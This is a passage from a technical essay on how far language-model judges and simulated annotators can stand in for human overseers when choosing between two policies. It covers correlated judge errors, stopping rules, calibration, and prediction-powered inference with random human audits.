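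The effective number of votes describes how precisely a panel's average is known, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. For example, one panel might be right with probability 0.82 on four fifths of the questions and 0.42 on the rest, the same figures as for the people who saw a shared draft. Another might be right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.58 on the other half. Both have an average accuracy of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.13, so 25 members count as about six votes. But at a lead of eight, the first panel errs on 18.6% of questions and the second on 3.5%. With still larger leads, the first panel's error rate approaches 20% and the second's approaches zero. Correlation keeps a stopping rule from reaching a low error rate when it makes the majority favor the wrong answer on some questions, and otherwise only increases the number of votes the rule needs.

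### Nine judges worth about two votes

The most thorough measurement of this correlation concerns models that answer as themselves. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each question, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

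The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Their majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation allowed for some questions being harder for everyone. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the 22-point gap between the two majorities, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions.

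Agreement among the nine judges was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would have been. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, it would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such question if they were independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers on the questions where the judges disagreed, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

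The result changed little when Kohli varied the method. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the outputs left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, as an overseer does in a comparison. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. The panel was right on 92.7% of the pairs, below the 95.5% of its best member and the 99.5% expected if the judges' errors were independent. RewardBench has a fixed answer key, so this test doesn't show how correlated the errors would be on pairs where the right answer depends on the overseers' tastes.

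For human annotators, Kohli reports effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, roughly twice the models' figures. Kohli drew ten labels for each question from the pool of a hundred instead of following the same people across questions. This treats annotators as interchangeable and removes any habits that particular people share. The figures imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, which come entirely from some questions dividing people more than others.

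The human panel also has an advantage that its effective number doesn't capture. The right answer is whatever most people chose, so if the sample of people is large enough, its majority will eventually match it. Correlation among people therefore only slows a stopping rule down. The same holds for overseers, whose own majority defines the right answer in a comparison. A panel of models may still settle on the wrong answer however large it is, and every model was wrong on 51 of Kohli's questions.

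### Other models, other prompts, other personas

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found nearly the same correlation on a different task. They combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges, which checked whether product descriptions on a shopping site supported claims such as "colour: silver". The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges using the same model and 0.34 between judges using different models. Panels of three judges were right 91.8% of the time on average when they used three models with one prompt each, and 89.9% when they used one model with three prompts. Simulated annotators usually differ only in their prompts, so 0.53 is probably the better estimate for them, although the prompts in this experiment varied the instructions and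 not the persona.

Here the panel did improve on its members. The majority of all 21 judges was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Part of this advantage may come from the answer key, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the labels without human review when the panel agreed with the label their data generator had intended. An expert who audited a sample of those labels overturned none of the 100 unanimous ones, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, still lower than the 9.1% in Kohli's experiment. The likely explanation is that the text usually contained the answer, so most of the judges were rarely wrong on the same question, even though the correlation was about the same.

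Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different companies and designs.

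A comparison has only one wrong option, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The relevant measure is therefore how often they err on the same questions. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this in a task where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the differences between each model's rating and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with several options. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

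Most of these models are no longer the strongest available. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and shared errors, which gives little reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be independent.

Asking one model repeatedly is the cheapest way to produce many votes, but it yields the fewest effective ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on pairs of responses chosen to be misleading. The correlation between samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. By the formula, unlimited samples would be worth at most 1.06 independent votes from a Qwen3 judge and 1.5 from a MiniMax judge. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one sample and 48.2% with a majority vote over five samples.

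Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of these juries with a beta-binomial model, which has the same structure as the shared-leaning example. Each question has its own accuracy, drawn from a smooth distribution instead of two fixed values, and the votes on that question are independent draws. The model's typical error was less than one percentage point, compared with eight or nine for predictions that assumed independence. With an average accuracy of 0.7 and Kohli's correlation of 0.39, about 25% of questions in this model have an accuracy below one half. If a stopping rule required an ever larger lead, its error would therefore settle at about a quarter, as it did in the shared-leaning example.

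Having models answer as many different people may do little to reduce the correlation between their errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as randomly chosen residents of 12 countries, then compared the share choosing each option with real survey results. All six models shared 58% of the error variance. After allowing for the individual error that remains in an average of six, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two models. About two thirds of the shared error was also the same in every country, so changing the nationality in the prompt left most of it in place. Shared errors bias the average prediction, and disagreement between models can't reveal them because it measures only where the models differ.

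Detailed personas don't seem to solve the problem either. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews work on "digital twins", simulated annotators built from extensive data about particular people. Across 19 preregistered studies, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented (about 0.2 on average) and varied less than the people's answers. A hundred twins therefore provide much less information than a hundred people about who would disagree with the majority and on which questions.

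### What better aggregation can recover

Kohli tested whether three established methods of combining votes could recover information that a plain majority may waste. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, reached 70.7% on the sentence questions, slightly worse than the majority's 72.0%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy reached 72.2%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority and independent voting. The third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority on another dataset.

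The Dawid–Skene method assumes conditional independence, so its failure here is not surprising. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop that assumption. An Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a coupling, which measures how strongly they tend to vote yes together. For a given right answer, the probability of a pattern of votes J₁, …, J_K, each 0 or 1, is proportional to

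exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where h holds the tendencies, W holds the couplings, and the second sum runs over pairs. The fitting procedure needs no human labels. It guesses the right answers from the current tendencies and couplings, re-estimates both from those guesses, and repeats.

The couplings between judges matter most when they depend on the right answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, yet a rule that assumes independence still makes mistakes however many judges are added. If the right answer is "no", the judges lean moderately towards "no". If it is "yes", they agree strongly with one another, usually on "yes" but sometimes on "no". Under the independence assumption, near-unanimity for "no" is overwhelming evidence for "no". But such strong agreement occurs only when the right answer is "yes", so a rule that accounts for the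 couplings answers "yes", and its error falls to zero as the panel grows.

The method also beat a weighted majority vote on real data. With ten judges, it correctly identified whether a passage answers a question about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the weighted majority. Its accuracy was 79% compared with 69% on whether a comment is toxic, as judged by human annotators, and 80% compared with 74% on whether a summary is accurate.

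For comparisons, though, there is less to gain. Judges may agree in different ways on toxic and non-toxic text, but in a comparison A and B are arbitrary names, which a careful project assigns at random. Swapping the names changes which answer is right without changing the agreement between judges, so the couplings must be the same in both cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that the best rule is then a weighted vote. Weights help when a panel contains a few near-copies and some more independent judges. A hundred simulated annotators from one model are close to interchangeable, so they would get about the same weight, and the weighted vote would become a majority vote again.

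The shared-leaning example shows a harder limit. With the names assigned at random, about 90% of the votes favour A on half the questions and B on the other half. This pattern would be the same whether the leaning were right on three quarters of the questions or only one quarter, so no analysis of the votes can distinguish the two cases. A method that assumes the annotators are usually right can conclude that the figure is three quarters, but it still can't tell which questions the leaning gets wrong, so it can't get the error below 25%. Only information from outside the panel can lower it further. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking their models on small sets of labelled examples. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies panels that check factual claims, checks risky agreements against outside evidence instead of trusting the consensus.

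### Stopping when a model keeps giving the same answer

Some recent stopping rules avoid the problem of correlated errors by offering a weaker guarantee. Users of language models often sample the same model many times and keep its most frequent answer, a technique called self-consistency. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives a rule for stopping once that answer is clear. If the model gives only two different answers, this is the lead rule from the original example, except that the 0.7 is now the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. Repeated samples of one model on one question are independent draws, so the rule's guarantee holds if that probability is correct.

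When a model gives more than two answers, Huang and colleagues learn the likely shape of its answer distribution from earlier questions. They then track only the counts of the two most frequent answers and the combined count of the rest. They prove that if the distribution is known, this works as well as tracking every answer in the limit of very small δ.

Huang and colleagues report separately how often a rule finds the model's favourite answer and how often that answer is right. On a set of common-sense questions, with a target of 97.5%, their new rule found GPT-4o mini's favourite 99.1% of the time with 3.3 samples on average, and its answers were right 85.5% of the time. An older rule that doesn't learn from earlier questions found the favourite every time with 6.3 samples, and its answers were right 86.0% of the time. Nearly doubling the samples hardly improved accuracy, even though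 it eliminated the remaining errors in finding the favourite. They leave open what to do when the favourite is wrong.

The stopping rule in Li and Li's *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) needs no probabilities. It starts from a fixed budget of samples and stops when the remaining ones could no longer change the winner, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's rule for elections. With a budget of 16, it used 28 to 30% fewer samples and gave the same answer as the full budget every time. The guarantee that the two answers match holds even if the samples depend on one another, but in Li and Li's words it "preserves errors as well as correct decisions".

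They also show that if the favourite answer's probability exceeds the runner-up's by m, the share of samples the rule saves approaches m/(1 + m) as the budget grows and never exceeds one half. For a 70–30 split, m is 0.4 and the saving approaches 29%. For the 90–10 split in the shared-leaning example, it approaches 44%. The rule saves more when the model answers more consistently, including on questions where it is consistently wrong.

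More samples don't remove those errors. Li and Li analysed public data in which a Llama model answered competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. As the number of samples per problem increased from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 80% to 95%, but the most frequent answer remained right on only about 60% of problems.

Changing the input between samples can help by varying a model's errors. When Li and Li asked a model to sort 16 words and shuffled the words before each attempt, the accuracy of the most frequent answer rose from 57% to 79%, although single attempts were no more accurate. The wrong votes were split among more answers, so a wrong answer won less often. On 768 held-out multiple-choice questions, shuffling made almost no difference. A comparison between two options has only one wrong answer, so the wrong votes can't be split.

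When applied to the simulated annotators with the shared leaning, the lead-of-four rule identifies the option they favour on more than 99.9% of questions. The overseers prefer that option on only 75% of questions.

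## Can predicted answers alone justify stopping?

A language model's predicted answers cost so little that a project could use them to choose between two options without asking anyone. The lead-of-four rule is a poor way to do this, because it only finds the option that the model predicts more often. Ao and colleagues prove that no rule can be δ-correct if it uses predictions alone and nobody knows anything about the model's bias, even if the rule weighs each prediction differently or collects millions of them.

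### Two worlds with the same predictions

The proof describes two possible worlds. In both, a model scores outputs from options A and B, and each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever option produced the output. People would rate the same outputs from 0 to 1 and would rate one option higher.

| | Human rating when the model's score is 0 | Human rating when the model's score is 1 | Average human rating |
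|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Worse option | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the first world A is the better option, and in the second world B is. A rule that never asks a person can use only the scores, which follow the same distribution in both worlds. It therefore picks A with the same probability p in both, however it uses the scores and whenever it stops. It errs with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. No such rule can be δ-correct for any δ below 0.5, or do better than a coin toss in the worst case.

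The argument also works when the scores clearly favour one option. Suppose the model gives A an average score of 0.7 and B an average of 0.5. In one case, both averages match the human ratings. In the other, B's score is accurate but the model overrates A by 0.3, so people would give A only 0.4 and B is better. A rule that follows the scores will almost always pick A in both cases, even though this is wrong in the second, and more predictions only strengthen the apparent evidence for A. In a synthetic test by Ao and colleagues where the bias differed between options, a policy that used only the model's scores never identified the best one.

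A bias that is the same for every option does no harm, because it doesn't change their order. The proof also doesn't imply that predictions are usually wrong. A project may well be in the first world, but ruling out the second requires some other source of information.

### Simulated answers as a head start

A more cautious project might use simulated answers to set the starting lead, then collect human answers until the rule stops. Suppose simulated annotators favour A, so the project starts the lead-of-four rule with A two ahead. Each overseer still names the right option with probability 0.7. If A is right, the mean number of human answers falls from 9.3 to 4.9 and the error rate falls from 3.3% to 0.5%. If B is right, the mean rises to 11.3 and the error rate to 18.3%.

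The project could get the error back below 5% by requiring a total lead of six before announcing A. But people would then have to supply a lead of four for A on their own, as before. The rule would need an average of 9.9 human answers if A is right and 14.2 if B is right, so the project would have needed fewer if it had ignored the simulated answers.

Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, study a decision-maker who starts with old data about several options and then collects new data, as in a clinical trial that follows earlier trials on different patients. Simulated answers can be treated as old data, since their averages may also differ from those of human answers. The paper proves that, without a known limit on this difference, any δ-correct method that saves new samples when the old data are good will sometimes, when they are misleading,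 need more new samples than a method that ignores them. Even unlimited old data would not help, because the bias would still be unknown.

The LUCB-H algorithm avoids this problem by requiring a bias bound V for each option. The bound must be at least as large as the true difference between the option's averages in the old and new data. LUCB-H builds on LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for every option, samples the two options most in contention, and stops when the leader's interval lies above all the others.

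LUCB-H calculates two intervals for each option. The first uses only the N new answers and extends √(2 ln(kt/δ)/N) on either side of their average, where k is the number of options and t is the current round. The second pools the new answers with T old ones, and extends

√(2 ln(kt/δ)/(N + T)) + V × T/(N + T)

on either side of the pooled average. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, and the second allows for the worst bias that V permits. The algorithm then uses the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits.

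Suppose there are two options, δ is 0.05, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 1. After 50 new answers per option, the interval from new answers alone extends about 0.55 on either side. With 1,000 old answers per option and a V of 0.1, the pooled interval extends 0.22. With a V of 0.5, it extends 0.60, so the old answers add little. As the amount of old data grows, the pooled interval shrinks toward V on either side. Old data alone can therefore separate two options only if their old averages differ by more than 2V.

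How small V has to be depends on how close the options are. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit, up to constant factors, on the number of new answers LUCB-H needs. For each weaker option, old data lower this limit by

T × max(1 − 4η/Δ, 0),

where Δ is the option's distance from the best one and η is V plus the old average minus the true average. If the old data happen to be unbiased, η equals V, and the formula gives a saving only when V is below a quarter of Δ. To benefit from unbiased simulated answers about two options that differ by 0.1, a project would have to know in advance that the bias was below 0.025.

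In simulations with five options, LUCB-H needed far fewer new samples than LUCB when the old data were helpful, and about as many when they were misleading. But the helpful data were close to ideal, because they understated every weaker option by 0.2, the same as V in the main tests, which made η zero. The saving shrank when Yang and colleagues increased V. When they set V too low, small errors for the weaker options did little harm, but LUCB-H could do worse than LUCB if the bound for the best option was wrong. A V below the true bias also removes the guarantee, since the pooled interval may no longer contain the true average.

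Yang and colleagues suggest taking the bound from past records, expert knowledge or statistical estimates of how much the data have shifted. An expert seems unlikely to know a language model's bias on a new question to within 0.025. Measuring the bias directly, by asking people about the same options, takes more human answers than comparing the options without the model. With a standard deviation of 1, estimating one option's average to within 0.025 takes about 6,100 human answers, whereas about 770 per option are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between the two. Comparing each prediction with a human answer to the same question can take far fewer answers if the two usually agree, but the project then no longer relies on predictions alone. The remaining possibility is to learn about the bias from other questions that people have already answered.

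### How many simulated answers may count

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use such questions to limit how many simulated answers a project may count. To show why a limit is needed, they give the example of a question to which 40% of people would say yes, but 60% of a model's simulated respondents would. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and with 18 or more it is narrow but misses the true 40%.

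The method starts with m calibration questions whose human answers are known. For each question, the model simulates many respondents, and the method builds one interval from the first simulated answer, another from the first two, and so on. It then finds the largest k such that, at k and at every smaller number of answers, the intervals miss the human sample average on at most a share α/2 of the calibration questions. For the new question, it builds an interval from k simulated answers.

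The threshold is α/2 because the average from a sample of people only approximates the true human average. When an interval misses the true average, the sample average falls on the side of the true average farther from the interval about half the time, so the interval misses the sample average too. The share of intervals that miss the sample average is therefore at least about half the share that miss the true average.

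Huang and colleagues prove that the interval for the new question contains the true human average with probability at least

1 − (α + √(2/m))/(1 − 2η).

Here η measures how unevenly human sample averages fall above and below the true average, which differs from its meaning in LUCB-H. It is close to zero when each question has many human answers. A more general version, for questions with several possible answers, guarantees at least 1 − α − (1/γ)√(1/(2m)), where γ is the confidence level of the intervals built from human answers. With γ = 0.5, the value the paper uses, the two formulas agree when η is zero.

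The term √(2/m) shrinks slowly as the number of calibration questions, m, grows. The public opinion experiment used 231 calibration questions, so a target of 95% came with a proven guarantee of only about 86%. Reducing that gap to one percentage point would take 20,000 calibration questions. In practice, the method did much better than the proof requires, with an error rate on held-out questions close to or below the target.

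The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, which makes them exchangeable (reordering them would not change any probabilities). The population, the model and the prompting procedure must also stay the same. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over questions. An interval that always succeeds on 90% of questions and succeeds half the time on the other 10% meets a 95% target, and nobody can tell from the simulated answers which kind a question is. The guarantee also covers only the single interval at the chosen k, so it would not protect someone who checked the interval after every simulated answer and stopped as soon as it excluded a tie.

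Huang and colleagues use k to estimate how many people a model is worth. They treat the model as if its answers came from a fixed group of real people, so asking it more often only samples the same group again. On 385 opinion questions put to Americans, GPT-4o did best of eight models and was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated pupils, every model was worth around 20 or fewer. This number reflects how far the model's average lies from the human one, so it differs from the effective number of votes, which measures how much respondents' errors overlap.

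If answers split evenly, an ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about 13 percentage points either side of 50% with 58 people, and about 22 points with 20. So a model whose simulated answers are as informative as answers from 58 people may settle a comparison that divides overseers 70–30, but not one that divides them 55–45, however many answers it produces.

Still, many projects would ask fewer than 58 people about a single comparison. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that models can estimate a group's average opinion on subjective questions better than human annotators can, including annotators from the group. They argue that the conditions for this are common in practice. They attribute the advantage partly to low variance (a model's estimates fluctuate little) and do not claim that a model shares the group's experience. They also identify limits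 beyond which human judgement remains essential.

Low variance can make a biased model estimate more accurate than a small human sample. If a group splits 70–30, an estimate from asking n of its members is typically off by √(0.21/n), which is ten percentage points for 21 people. A model whose estimate is always ten points off is therefore more accurate, on average, than any sample of fewer than 21 people. A project that can collect only five human answers per question might reasonably prefer the model's estimate.

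A δ-correct rule needs more than predicted answers, because it can stop only once the chance of a wrong result is below δ. Sampling error shrinks as more people answer, but the model's ten-point bias does not shrink as it predicts more answers. That bias leaves the majority unchanged on a 70–30 question but can reverse it on a 55–45 question. The project also has to know that the bias is ten points rather than thirty, which it can learn only from human answers.

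### Deciding when to trust the model

A project can also use predictions for some comparisons and leave the rest to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that accepts a model's verdict only when the model's estimated confidence is high enough. If a cheap model's confidence is too low, the comparison goes to a stronger one, and if no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. A project could send these unresolved comparisons to its overseers, a step the method does not include.

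The method measures confidence with simulated annotators. In the main version, the model receives five examples of one real annotator's choices and predicts what that annotator would choose in a new comparison. It does the same for four other annotators. The method then averages the five sets of predicted probabilities, chooses the option with the higher average, and uses that average as its confidence. Disagreement among the simulated annotators lowers the confidence. On a set of chatbot comparisons, this halved GPT-4's calibration error, the typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual rate of agreement with people.

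The guarantee comes from a separate set of comparisons that people have already judged. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step, counting how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human ones. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for sampling error, and it stops lowering the threshold before this limit exceeds the tolerance α. If α and δ are both 0.1 and 200 calibration comparisons pass the threshold, at most 14 (7%) may disagree with the human verdict, which leaves a safety margin of three percentage points.

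The accepted verdicts then agree with the human preference at a rate of at least 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration comparisons. As in Huang and colleagues' method, the proof requires that new comparisons are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration comparisons.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons from Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement, a δ of 0.1 and 500 calibration comparisons. It gave a verdict on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 agreed with people only about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. Choosing GPT-4's threshold without the safety margin met the target in 54.4% of splits. On comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90%, the full method gave a verdict on 55.7% and met the target in 90.8% of splits.

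People tended to disagree more on the comparisons that the method left without a verdict. When several people judged each comparison, an average of 81.5% sided with the majority on those the method declined, compared with 90.2% on those it accepted. It makes sense to collect human answers where people are more divided, but this also means the method saves the most human answers on comparisons that would have needed the fewest anyway.

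A high rate of agreement between the model and people is not enough to identify the better of two policies. Suppose the method accepts 100 comparisons between policies A and B, and people would prefer A in 55 of them. The model's answers match people's in 85 comparisons, which meets the guaranteed rate, but in the other 15 people prefer A and the model picks B. The model's answers then favor B by 60 to 40, even though people prefer A overall.

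The agreement rate provides a bias bound supported by evidence, which LUCB-H lacked. If the model and the people disagree on at most 15% of accepted comparisons, their shares for A can differ by at most 15 percentage points. If the model judges 63.2% of comparisons and people judge the rest, each policy's share of the combined results is off by at most about 9.5 points. A policy that wins more than 59.5% of the combined results is therefore the one people prefer, apart from sampling error and the chance δ that calibration failed. The calibration comparisons must involve the same two policies, because if the 15% limit holds only on average over many pairs, disagreement on one pair can be much higher.

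### When calibration no longer applies

Calibration uses the bias measured on one set of comparisons to estimate the unknown bias on another, so it works only if the two are similar. The most obvious threat is a change in topics. Suppose a model disagrees with people on 5% of accepted comparisons about everyday tasks and 30% of those about political questions. If political questions make up a fifth of the accepted calibration comparisons, the overall disagreement is 10%. If they later make up half, it rises to 17.5%, even though neither the model nor the people have changed.

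The results of Huang and colleagues suggest how large the effect could be. Suppose a project calibrates on questions where a model's answers are as informative as those of 58 people, then uses the same number of simulated answers on questions where they are only as informative as those of 20. The intervals will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. If the model's errors roughly follow a bell curve, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time will contain it about 75% of the time.

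Some differences between the calibration and test data do little harm. Jung and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena data so that no chatbot judged in the test set appeared in the calibration set. At a target of 85%, the method still succeeded in 91.0% of runs, and it gave a verdict on 55.4% of comparisons instead of 63.2%. This is encouraging for projects that keep evaluating new systems, but the judging models were the same in both sets, and the human verdicts came from visitors to the same website.

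A change of overseers can matter even if the questions stay the same. Crowdworkers or website visitors often supply the calibration answers, while the overseers may be doctors, a company's safety staff or the citizens of another country. If a model disagrees with the crowdworkers on 10% of comparisons, and the crowdworkers disagree with the overseers on 20%, the model may disagree with the overseers on as many as 30%, though the calibration data would still show 10%.

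The model can change too. Ao and colleagues list drift over time among the known problems of model judges, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. Changing the prompt has the same effect, because the confidence threshold and the number of simulated answers were chosen for the old prompt. An upgrade can also make a model worse at reproducing how people disagree about questions, even if it gets better at answering them. On the opinion questions, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was worth more human respondents than GPT-5 mini, a much newer model.

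The predictions may look normal after any of these changes, and the old calibration data will still support the old guarantee. Only new human answers can show that the guarantee no longer holds. If a project collects them on a random sample of its current questions, it can also use them to correct the predictions.

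## How can predicted answers be used without losing the guarantee?

A project can use a model's predictions and keep its guarantee if it also asks people some of the questions, chosen at random with known probabilities. Predictions alone can't justify stopping, because they don't show how biased the model is. The project can use the human answers to measure that bias on its own questions and subtract it. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

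### Correcting the average

Suppose a developer wants to know whether overseers prefer policy A or policy B. For each of many prompts, a language model predicts which policy's output an overseer would choose. Let F be 1 if the model predicts A and 0 if it predicts B, and let Y be the overseer's own answer, coded the same way. The developer wants to estimate the average of Y, which is the share of comparisons that A wins.

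After each prediction, a computer decides at random whether to send the question to an overseer. The chance that it does is the audit probability, π. The overseer gives a clean answer, meaning one given without sight of any model's answer to the question. Each question then contributes a corrected value Z:

Z = F if nobody audits the question, and

Z = F + (Y − F)/π if an overseer does.

The corrected estimate is the average of Z over all the questions. In Ao and colleagues' version, this is the average prediction plus the average weighted difference between human answers and the model's predictions.

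Dividing by π compensates for the questions that nobody audits. If π is 0.1, each audited difference stands in for ten. Take a question where the model predicts A and the overseer would choose B, so F is 1 and Y is 0. Nine times out of ten there is no audit and Z is 1. One time in ten there is an audit and Z is 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. The average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0,

which is the overseer's answer. The same happens for any prediction, because the average of Z is

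F + π × (Y − F)/π = Y.

The prediction cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Correlated mistakes, such as the same error repeated on a thousand questions, don't bias it either, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent. But bad predictions make Z vary more, which widens the interval around the estimate.

### Two thousand predictions

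Suppose the model makes 2,000 predictions and favours A in 60% of them. An ordinary 95% interval around 0.60 extends only 0.02 on either side, so A seems clearly preferred.

With an audit probability of 0.1, overseers answer about 200 of these questions. In 40 of them the model predicted A and the overseer chose B, and in 10 the model predicted B and the overseer chose A. The mean difference is (10 − 40)/200 = −0.15, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, which puts B ahead.

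The interval around this estimate is much wider. The variance of Z is the variance of the human answers plus a term for the differences that nobody checked:

0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.1)/0.1 ≈ 2.5,

where 0.25 is the share of audited questions on which the overseer and the model disagreed. Dividing by 2,000, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.07. The interval runs from 0.38 to 0.52 and includes 0.5, so the developer has to keep asking. It is also no narrower than an interval from the 200 human answers alone, since this model is wrong too often to save any human work.

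### Stopping at any time

The interval of ±0.07 is valid only if the developer planned to look at the results once, after 2,000 questions. The corrected values also have the stronger property needed to stop at any time. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of the next Z is the true share of comparisons that A wins. If we subtract that share from each Z and keep a running total, the expected change in the total is zero at every step. This makes the total a martingale, the same kind of fair game as the bets used earlier to explain anytime-valid guarantees.

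The property still holds if the model learns from earlier audits and the audit probability changes from one question to the next. The prediction and the audit probability may depend on the past and on the current question, but both must be fixed before the overseer answers.

In the betting version, a gambler bets against the claim that A wins at least half of the comparisons. The gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each question by

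1 − 0.02 × (Z − 0.5).

When no overseer contradicts the model, a prediction of A multiplies the money by 0.99 and a prediction of B multiplies it by 1.01. The multiplier is 1.19 if an overseer chooses B after the model predicted A, and 0.81 if an overseer chooses A after the model predicted B. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%.

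After the 2,000 questions in the example, the gambler has about 2.9 units, far short of the 20 the developer needs to announce B. If later questions follow the same pattern, the gambler will reach 20 after about 5,700 questions in total, of which overseers will have answered about 570.

### Why averaging the doubtful cases fails

Auditing questions at random seems wasteful when the model assigns high confidence to some answers and low confidence to others. A developer might prefer to send people only the low-confidence questions and average their answers.

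Suppose the model is doubtful about 400 of the 2,000 questions and confident about the other 1,600. Overseers prefer A on 65% of the doubtful questions and 40% of the confident ones, or 45% overall. If people answer only the doubtful questions, A will appear to win easily with 65%, because the audits never reach the confident questions, where most of the evidence for B lies.

Auditing a few confident questions doesn't solve the problem if the developer still takes a plain average. Let the audit probability be 0.3 for doubtful questions and 0.05 for confident ones. This gives 120 audits of the first kind and 80 of the second, and the plain average of the answers is

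(120 × 0.65 + 80 × 0.40)/200 = 0.55,

which still favours A. Dividing by the audit probabilities makes the 120 answers count for 400 questions and the 80 answers for 1,600. The average is then 0.45, as it should be.

Ao and colleagues prove that a plain average of selected audits can rank two options wrongly no matter how many answers a project collects. In their example, people check every output the model scores above 0.5 and a small fraction of the rest. If that fraction is 10%, the audited answers average 0.70 for the first option and 0.32 for the second. The true averages are 0.50 and 0.625, so the audits favor the worse option, and collecting more of them makes this error more certain.

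A project can concentrate its audits on doubtful questions, as long as it gives every question some chance of an audit and weights the answers accordingly.

### Choosing among several options

Ao and colleagues' algorithm, PP-LUCB, uses these corrected estimates to choose among several options. It decides which options to evaluate in the same way as LUCB, but its intervals surround the corrected estimates. The model scores an output from each chosen option, and a random draw decides whether a person scores it too. The stopping condition is also LUCB's:

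lower limit of the leader > upper limit of every other option.

This rule is δ-correct because its intervals are confidence sequences, built so that all of them contain the true averages at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the leader's true average is above its lower limit and each rival's true average is below that rival's upper limit, so the leader at the moment of stopping must be the best option.

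The audit rule has people check more of the questions where the model's answers tend to be far from theirs. Let g be the average squared difference between the model's answers and people's answers for some kind of question. Auditing those questions with probability π contributes g/π to the variance of the estimate. For a fixed number of audits, the total variance is smallest when π is proportional to √g. If g is 0.25 for one kind of question and 0.05 for another, people should check the first kind √5, or about 2.2, times as often. PP-LUCB estimates √g from earlier audits, scales the probabilities to fit the budget, and keeps them at or above a chosen minimum.

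In simulations with four options, this rule cost about half as much as auditing every question with the same probability. In a test with just the two kinds of question described above, it saved only 21% when the algorithm knew g in advance and 8% when it had to learn g from the audits.

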